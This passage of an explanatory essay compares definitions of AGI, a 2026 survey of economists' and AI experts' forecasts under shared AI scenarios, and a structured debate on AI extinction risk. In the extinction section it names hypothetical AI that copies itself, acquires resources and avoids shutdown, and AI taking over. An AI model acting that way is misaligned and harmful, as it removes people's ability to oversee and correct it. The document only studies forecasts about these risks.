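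ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition covers every skill that people can learn, so a finite test can show that a system falls short of it but not that a system meets it.

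Marcus reached a similar verdict in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and took some satisfaction that it wrote down the rules of each game in symbols, a method he had long recommended. He thought the key question was how robust this ability would be in open-ended, real-world tasks.

### Which systems count

Some people do state a definition before they give a verdict. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick uses "AGI" for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. The main definitions and verdicts compare as follows:

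| Definition | Unit | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-authors | Breadth and depth of behaviour | An individual human's general competence | Leading language models, February 2026: AGI |
| Marcus and co-authors | Flexibility and reliability in new situations | Not specified | Language models, 2026: not AGI |
| *Levels of AGI* | Percentile of human performance, across many tasks | Competent | ChatGPT and Gemini, 2024: Emerging |
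| Hendrycks and co-authors | Ten cognitive abilities | 100% | GPT-5, October 2025: 57%, not AGI |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency of learning new skills | Any human skill, as efficiently as a human | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: not declared AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Outperforms humans at most of it | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026: undecided |
| Mollick | Intellectual tasks on a computer | As good as most experts at most tasks | Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026: almost |

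The seven verdicts in the table concern different systems at different times. GPT-5's score from October 2025 is weak evidence about Astra, and Hendrycks and his co-authors might well give a newer model a higher total. To find out how much of the dispute comes from definitions alone, someone would have to apply all seven definitions to the same system in the same month.

Some people treat the dispute itself as evidence of how close AGI is. The forum post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares it to a trip to New York, where travellers agree on the destination from far away and start arguing about which neighbourhood they meant only as they get close. Huxiu, by contrast, argues that the disputes would have stopped if AI had crossed the threshold.

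In the replies to the post, one reader put the first view in terms of probability. If people are much more likely to quarrel over AGI when it exists than when it doesn't, then the quarrel makes its existence more probable. Another reader pointed out that people also disagree about things that haven't happened, such as what the Second Coming will look like. People will quarrel over AGI whenever a system meets some definitions and fails others, and this could go on for two years or for thirty. The dispute is therefore decent evidence that AI has met the easiest definitions, but hardly any evidence about when it will meet the hardest.

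### Fixing the definition or dropping the word

One remedy would be for everyone to adopt a single definition of AGI. Researchers could then compare results over time, and a company that announced AGI would have to show its score. Astra's results show that everyone would also have to agree on the harness, the budget and the human comparison group. But developers would train their models for a fixed test, and it might then stop measuring what it was chosen to measure.

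Agreement might also be impossible if AGI is one of Gallie's essentially contested concepts. Gallie, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, gave art and democracy as examples. Calling a country democratic partly praises it, so people care which countries get the label. Democracy also has several parts, including elections, equality and participation, and people rank them differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use as the best account of examples they all admire. More facts about a country's elections don't end the argument, because the two sides disagree about how much elections matter.

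AGI fits this description fairly well. Calling a machine AGI credits it with something people value, and the concept's parts include breadth, reliability, speed of learning and autonomy. It's less clear that everyone shares an example, and Aguilera Briones leaves this open. Humans are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that even they have general intelligence. Gallie's idea explains why progress from GPT-4 to Astra hasn't ended the argument, but further progress might. If a system did virtually everything that top humans can do, faster and cheaper, it would meet nearly every definition in the table, and those who still disagreed would mostly be people who care about how it works inside.

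Others would rather drop the term "artificial general intelligence". The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that he didn't think it mattered whether AI systems were generally intelligent, because attempts to measure this don't show what the systems are useful for. He is right for most practical decisions. A hospital needs to know how often a model misses a tumour, and a forecaster can ask when AI will do a given job.

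But dropping the term "AGI" may only move the disagreement to another word. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, two days after a researcher at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, LeCun replied that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was judging AI by one very hard problem and LeCun by an ordinary skill, so they could agree about the proof and the cars and still disagree about superintelligence. Dropping "AGI" also doesn't help with laws and contracts that already use it.

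The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested a way to choose between definitions without asking which is true. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. His example was "fish". People once used the word for whales too, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because more generalizations held for all the animals it covered. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. These requirements can conflict. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is far more exact than "general intelligence", but much less similar to what people meant by that term.

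The best definition of AGI depends on who needs it. A regulator that wants an early warning may prefer a low threshold and accept false alarms. Two companies that will owe each other money when AGI arrives need a clear event and an independent judge, even if the event captures only part of what they mean by intelligence. A forecaster needs something measurable every year. All three could use different definitions without disagreeing about AI, as long as none of them announced that AGI had arrived without saying which definition they meant.

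### Who gets to decide

OpenAI and Microsoft had to deal with this problem in their contract. From 2019, the terms reportedly let OpenAI decide for itself whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would continue until AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. Because the exclusivity would end at AGI, OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones, who traces these changes, notes that the companies didn't explain them publicly or say whether the panel still had a role.

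So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his words apparently had much less effect on Microsoft and OpenAI's obligations to each other than declaring AGI would have had a year earlier. That makes such statements easier to make, but it doesn't show that he was insincere.

Critics often suspect that companies choose definitions to suit their business. Marcus and his co-authors say that people have weakened the term as the commercial incentives to do so have grown, and Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers use, so he benefits if investors believe AGI has arrived. Chen and his co-authors also blame commercial interests, but for making the definition too strict. They argue that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning because they care about profitability, though nobody requires either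 of an intelligent person.

Company filings give some indirect evidence on whether AGI is partly a sales pitch. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* found 29 companies that had used terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" in filings to the US financial regulator since January 2023. Fourteen presented it as an opportunity and six as a risk. But of the 515 large companies he checked, only Meta had used such language in an annual report. Companies may be more cautious there because investors can sue over misleading statements. The figures fit the sales-pitch claim, but a company that sincerely expected AGI to be profitable would also call it an opportunity.

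Critics have interests too. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic, and ARC Prize exists to find tasks that people still do better than machines. Someone's interest is a reason to check their definition carefully, but it doesn't show that the definition is bad.

Aguilera Briones tries to make this check systematic. His framework, DAF-AGI, published as a preprint in June 2026, rates a definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

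- Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
- Does the definition require breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
- Does it specify whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a definition can be precise and still leave the decision to a company with a stake in the outcome.

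He rates OpenAI's charter partial on all five questions. Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions do best, with three high ratings each. He then applies the framework to the common argument that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Hendrycks's standard also refers to a well-educated adult, but it requires the whole profile, not just many tasks. Of the definitions he examines, only one based on performance at chosen tasks could support the claim with evidence from 2024 and 2025.

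Astra's results have since made part of that evidence outdated. Aguilera Briones cited the best entry in a 2025 contest, which scored 24% on an earlier ARC test, as a reason why AI had not met Chollet's standard. He also rated Chollet's definition highly for having a clear test. But when Astra scored 99.9% on a newer test, ARC Prize said that this was not enough for AGI. The test can show only that a system falls short of AGI, so "partial" might have been a fairer rating.

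Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself, so someone else might well give different ratings throughout. No independent group has tested whether others would reach the same results. He admits this, and also that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his wider research programme. A simple trial would be to give the five questions and the published definitions to a dozen people who disagree about AGI and see whether they at least agree on the ratings.

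## Economists and AI experts forecasting from the same written scenarios

Researchers can compare forecasters' views without first getting them to agree on what AGI is. They can describe in writing what AI will be able to do by a given year, ask everyone to assume the description is accurate, and see how much they still disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this method to forecast the US economy. If people disagree about AI's effects mainly because they imagine different kinds of AI, a shared description should bring their forecasts close together.

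The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with a final sample of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were split about equally between people at AI companies and policy researchers at think tanks. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour, so respondents had more time and reason to think than in most surveys. But the researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and few were willing to take part. They hoped to recruit about 50 famous economists, including Nobel laureates, but recruited only two.

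### What the scenarios say

Each respondent read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. These are some of the abilities they list:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Finishes years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Nearly all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
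| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |

In the rapid scenario, AI can also write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and the instructions included a warning that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on this distinction between ability and use, and all the forecasters had to observe it here.

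Progress may well be slow in robotics and rapid in software, so respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match. On average, the economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The AI experts' averages were almost the same, at 38%, 46% and 16%.

### The forecasts

Respondents first gave unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything they believe about AI and the economy. They then gave forecasts that assumed each scenario in turn. In January 2025, the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) was 62.6%. The economy was growing at about 2.4% a year.

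For 2025 to 2029, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year unconditionally and 3.3% with rapid AI. For the start of 2030, the median participation rates were 61% and about 59%. The groups differed more about 2050:

| Median forecast for 2050 | Growth, unconditional | Growth, rapid AI | Participation, unconditional | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
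| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The growth figures are yearly averages for 2045 to 2049. An economy growing at 3.5% doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. So economists and AI experts thought rapid AI was about equally likely but expected it to have quite different effects.

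The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, more than the economists did. In the rapid-AI scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2050 ranged from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. They compared the economists' forecasts of labour force participation, which were 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over, which they rounded down to 10 million. The estimate assumes that AI displaces almost nobody in the slow scenario. It also counts people who leave the labour force, not those who look for work without finding it. The median economist expected an unemployment rate of only 6% even with rapid AI progress.

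### Splitting the variance

To find out where the disagreement lay, the researchers pooled the individual forecasts and divided up their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If Y is the outcome, such as growth, and S is the scenario, then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

The term E[Var(Y|S)] is the variance within scenarios, or how much growth would still vary if everyone knew which scenario would happen. The term Var(E[Y|S]) is the variance between scenarios, or how much average growth differs from one scenario to another.

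In the pooled forecasts, both terms reflect disagreement between people as well as each person's own uncertainty, so the researchers split each term again. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Fay and Gus both give rapid AI a 20% chance. Both expect 2% growth without it. With it, Fay expects 6% and Gus still expects 2%. In either case, each forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point, or a variance of 1.

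Their average forecast is 4% with rapid AI and 2% without, so the variance between scenarios is 0.2 × 0.8 × (4 − 2)² = 0.64. If rapid AI happens, each forecast is two points from the 4% average, which gives a variance of 4. That scenario has a 20% chance, so disagreement within scenarios adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44.

Although Fay and Gus agree completely about AI's prospects, roughly a quarter of the variance is between scenarios. That quarter comes entirely from their shared uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

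Now suppose that Gus adopts Fay's view of the economy, but Fay raises her probability of rapid AI to 35% and Gus lowers his to 5%. They now disagree only about AI:

| Source of variance | They disagree about effects | They disagree about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.80 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.64 | 2.20 |
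| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | **2.44** | **3.56** |

To find out what people disagree about, then, one should compare the two disagreement rows and ignore the rest. For the 69 economists, the shares of the total variance were:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
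| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists' disagreement about how AI will affect growth by 2030 contributes roughly fifty times as much variance as their disagreement about which scenario will happen. The AI experts' forecasts show the same pattern, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for 62% of the variance in their forecasts of participation in 2050.

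The economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a Twitter thread about the study that gives a slightly different number. According to the thread, 5.2% of the variance is between scenarios and "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". The quoted text doesn't specify which outcome or group this covers. The paper gives exactly 5.2% only for wealth inequality in 2030, with economists and AI experts combined. Its figures for economists' growth forecasts are close, at 5.1% for 2030 and 5.3% for 2050. The thread's number may come from adding the rounded 4.9% and 0.3% in the table.

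The thread's explanation is a more serious error than its misplaced decimal point. Nearly all of the variance between scenarios reflects uncertainty, as it did for Fay and Gus, and disagreement about AI accounts for only about 0.3% of the total variance. The correct figure supports the researchers' conclusion more strongly than the thread's figure does.

### When disagreement about AI would matter more

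The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. After comparing published forecasts, he wrote that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right, because they looked at different people.

Disagreement about the probability of rapid AI affects growth forecasts much only if forecasters expect rapid AI to change growth much. The variance it adds is proportional to the square of the gap in average growth between scenarios. For the economists' 2030 forecasts, the shares in the table imply a gap of only about one percentage point. If they had all expected a gap of ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would have added about a hundred times as much variance, or about twice the variance from their disagreement about effects, assuming the latter stayed the same.

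So the finding depends on a belief most of these economists share, that even very capable AI would speed up growth only modestly. People who all expected such AI to cause explosive growth would mostly argue about when it will arrive. Kokotajlo's group and an economist who expects 3.5% growth might disagree about both its timing and its effect on growth.

### The history behind the forecasts

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. The researchers used a language model to identify and count the main themes, and checked its list by hand. To explain why capable AI would add so little to growth, economists most often said its effects would be slow and uneven. They cited electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others said no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

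Another popular case was the information technology boom of the late 1990s, which arguably raised total factor productivity growth (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) by about 0.65 percentage points a year. One economist forecast a similar jump by 2030 even with slow AI progress, followed by a return to the long-run average as the boom faded.

With rapid AI, economists' median forecast was for total factor productivity growth to rise from about 1% now to 2.0% in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050. Economists who rely on the 1990s as a comparison therefore need to explain why AI's effect would last when the 1990s boom faded, or else forecast a peak and a decline.

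These cases are more relevant here than in the dispute between Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor, because the rapid scenario assumes very capable AI. Anyone who expects explosive growth therefore has to explain why AI would spread faster than the other technologies did. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs from AI. A few thought GDP might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

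The superforecasters relied most on past growth rates, which is the simplest form of the outside view. Karger and colleagues note that the survey may have encouraged everyone to stay near past rates, because it displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also includes historical comparisons. US growth last exceeded 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth of households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. The median economist forecast that the richest tenth would hold 80% again by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly.

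These parallels show that the forecast levels aren't absurd, but they are weak evidence that the forecasts are right. Participation was low in the 1960s because far fewer women had paid jobs. A fall to 55% because AI had replaced workers, or made people rich enough to stop working, would be a new kind of event.

### Whether everyone imagined the same AI

The researchers' conclusion holds only if respondents pictured much the same AI when they read a given scenario. If they didn't, some disagreement about AI will look like disagreement about the economy.

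Disagreement within a scenario may partly reflect different assumptions about AI progress, because the scenarios and the forecasts cover different dates. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. Two economists could accept the rapid scenario and agree about its effects, yet give different forecasts because one expected the breakthroughs in 2027 and the other in late 2030. For the 2050 forecasts, the scenarios leave AI progress after 2030 open, so people who agree about 2030 can imagine very different AI twenty years later. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios is so much larger for labor force participation in 2050 than in 2030.

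The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may have imagined AI that barely met the description, while another may have imagined AI far beyond it. Some respondents also departed from the text. According to Karger and colleagues, they usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers find it reassuring that the departures were similar. But because of these departures, some forecasts labelled "rapid" are for a world without the capable robots in the description, and robots matter a great deal to how many people will still have jobs.

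Another weakness is that the calculation uses only two scenarios. Respondents gave a full range of uncertainty only for the rapid scenario and their unconditional forecast, so the researchers had to merge slow and moderate progress. But economists disagreed most about how likely those two were. The middle half of their probabilities for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for rapid progress.

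This probably doesn't change the result for growth in 2030. The economists' median forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Separating the two scenarios would move only about 3% of the total variance from within scenarios to between them, by a rough calculation from these medians. Even if all of that were disagreement about AI, disagreement about effects would still be more than three times as large.

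The forecasts also contain some noise. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, and dropped 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 because the fitted curves contradicted each other. They also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate. The cap hides some of the disagreement among the AI experts, about a quarter of whom forecast growth of 10% or more in 2050 in the rapid AI scenario.

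Evidence that doesn't depend on the variance calculation also supports the conclusion. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its standing panel of experts. The panel's median economist gave rapid AI a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the two groups' median growth forecasts for 2030 were almost the same. Both were 2.5% unconditionally, and with rapid AI they were 3.0% in the panel and 3.3% in the main survey. The panel's computer scientists read the same rapid scenario, and their median growth forecast was 5.0%.

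So doubling the probability of rapid AI made little difference to the economists' forecasts, while the computer scientists' forecasts were two points higher. They may have imagined more powerful AI when they read the description, or they may have known less about why economies grow slowly. An interviewer could find out by asking each of them what AI would be doing in a particular hospital or factory in 2030, and how that would affect its output.

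### Similar forecasts, different policies

Respondents also judged six policies, and people with similar forecasts often disagreed about them. For example, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a job guarantee, under which the government would fund a job paying at least $15 an hour for any adult who wanted one, even though the two groups' unconditional forecasts for growth and participation were fairly close.

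The economists predicted that the job guarantee would raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies. Their favourite, though, was retraining for displaced workers, which 72% supported even though they expected it to raise participation less. Karger and colleagues infer that economists weighed considerations beyond growth and participation. If so, better forecasts of the two would not have brought the economists and the public much closer on the job guarantee.

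## Eight weeks of structured debate on AI extinction risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with very different views on whether AI would destroy humanity this century to argue about it for eight weeks. Unlike the economists and AI experts who forecast from shared scenarios, they had to answer people who disagreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. The institute released the report in 2024, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

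The method is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds and then work together to gather it, usually with a neutral referee. Daniel Kahneman named it. In 2001 he published one with Ralph Hertwig, a fellow psychologist who disputed some of his findings on errors in judging probability, and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. They disagreed partly about how participants in the experiments had understood the word "and". They ran new experiments together and still interpreted some of the results differently.

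Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the institute asked participants to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

### The groups and the question

The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum and in video calls, where a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and then looked for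 cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that for at least a million years kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. This definition is so strict that it excludes a case where an AI seizes control of the world but leaves eight billion people alive.

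| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast fell five points because one participant lowered their forecast. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and the same person held that place at the start and the end. This person went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected in recent months. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. The participant could have learned this from the news, so the fall is weak evidence that the debate changed minds.

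Five other concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Two of the five cited the public or political response, one of whom went from 60% to 30%. A third went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions made it seem more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

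### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted. The sides might not have understood each other, or they might have expected different things to happen by 2030. They might have agreed about the near future but differed about the longer run. Or they might have disagreed about how the world works in general, including AI.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own. Both lists included the arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for extinction risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics were just as good at explaining why the concerned group worried. For example, they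 mentioned that nobody knows how to align a very capable AI and that companies have reasons to hurry.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in their paper's summary and strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they didn't test whether a neutral reader could tell a participant's summary of the other side's view from that side's own statement of it, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

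### How to score a crux

To find out whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the researchers needed to measure how good a crux was. Let U be the existential catastrophe and C the event in the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts U at 25% and C at 20%. If C happens, the forecast for U falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original forecast:

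0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster who expects new evidence to raise their forecast on average should raise it today. One sceptic realised this during the project. They saw about a 50% chance that they would change their mind in the next seven years, almost certainly towards more worry, and concluded that their current forecast was too low. They multiplied it by ten, which still left it at a tiny fraction of 1%.

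Since upward and downward changes cancel out, the score has to measure the size of a change regardless of its direction. In the example, the forecast would move by 18.8 points with a probability of 20% and by 4.7 points with a probability of 80%, or 7.5 points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred a logarithmic measure, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the forecast before and q the forecast after, the size of the change is:

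D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information (VOI) is the average of this over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, the example scores about 0.013. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.244 for the same person, so this crux scores about 5% as much as an oracle. The best crux for the median concerned participant also scored roughly 5% as much. For the median sceptic the figure was 9.5%, though a sceptic has less to learn from an oracle.

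The measure gives low scores to dramatic events that a forecaster considers very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave this only a 0.25% chance. Sceptics could hardly have had many powerful cruxes, because someone at 0.1% who saw more than a 10% chance of soon being at 1% would be contradicting themselves.

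### The best shared crux

A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so the researchers also calculated how far apart each pair of opponents would be once it resolved. The most useful question concerned METR, then called ARC Evals. Would it or a similar group find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

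| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The researchers report 21.48, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in points. By either figure, the best shared crux would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about one point.

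Even that point depends on blending their two probabilities. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. If Blake's 15% is right, it falls to about 20.9. So the two expect to converge only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Any convergence would come from Yael slowly becoming less worried over years without a positive finding. A positive finding would worry both of them more and push them further apart.

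Other cruxes meant a lot to one group and little to the other. These are the median forecasts of catastrophe for some of the 37 questions, depending on how each resolves:

| By 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
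| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere conformity, because if people whose reasoning you trust become much more worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But sceptics did not trust alignment researchers in this way, so learning whether those researchers had changed their minds would probably widen the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Riley, who gave catastrophe a 30% chance, and Claire, who gave it almost none. If alignment researchers don't become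 less worried, Riley's estimate rises to 33.8% and Claire's doesn't change.

The crux in the mathematics row may already have come true. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, so the crux is met if experts confirm the proof announced in November 2026 and credit Claude with the key steps. By these forecasts, that should change either side's view of extinction only a little. Faster economic growth, which people often cite in arguments about AI, would not change the median participant's view on either side.

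No single question about 2030 explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. Several together might explain more, but the researchers never asked how participants would react to a combination of events, such as METR finding the dangerous abilities in the same year that an AI interfered in an election.

### A wider question and a longer period

The two groups agreed about some important things beyond 2030. Both expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

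At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, the set included AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI causing people's average rating of their own lives to fall below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
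| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The totals of 40% and 30% are far closer together than the groups' starting figures of 25% and 0.1%, so much of the original gap may have come from the question asked.

Whether a broader definition of catastrophe narrows the gap between the groups depends on whether their forecasts are compared as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. On the original question, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the set of outcomes but keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio to less than five, and then extending the period reduces it to 1.3. By this measure, the strict definition accounted for most of the gap. In percentage points, however, the broader outcomes widen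 the gap from 20 to 27, because they raised the concerned group's forecast more than the sceptics'. Only the longer period narrows it, to 10.

Sceptics put the risk of extinction at 0.12%, but the median sceptic saw a 7.6% chance of something terrible within the century. People who hear only the first figure may wrongly assume that sceptics consider AI safe. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who largely shared the concerned group's views, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general and found the focus on it confusing and possibly misleading.

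The two groups' agreement over a thousand years also means less than it seems to. The sceptics' figures amount to a risk of roughly 0.1% a year until 2200, and even a small yearly risk adds up over ten centuries. The totals also combine different fears. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse. The groups resemble Dev and Emil, who gave similar dates for AGI but disagreed about every event those dates depended on.

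The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which matters to anyone deciding what to do now. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they expected robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

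Part of the 405-year difference may still come from how people interpret the word "displaced". The same reader asked whether humans would count as displaced if they followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, or if they gradually merged with AI. Two people who expected the same future could give very different dates if they disagreed about whether it counted as displacement.

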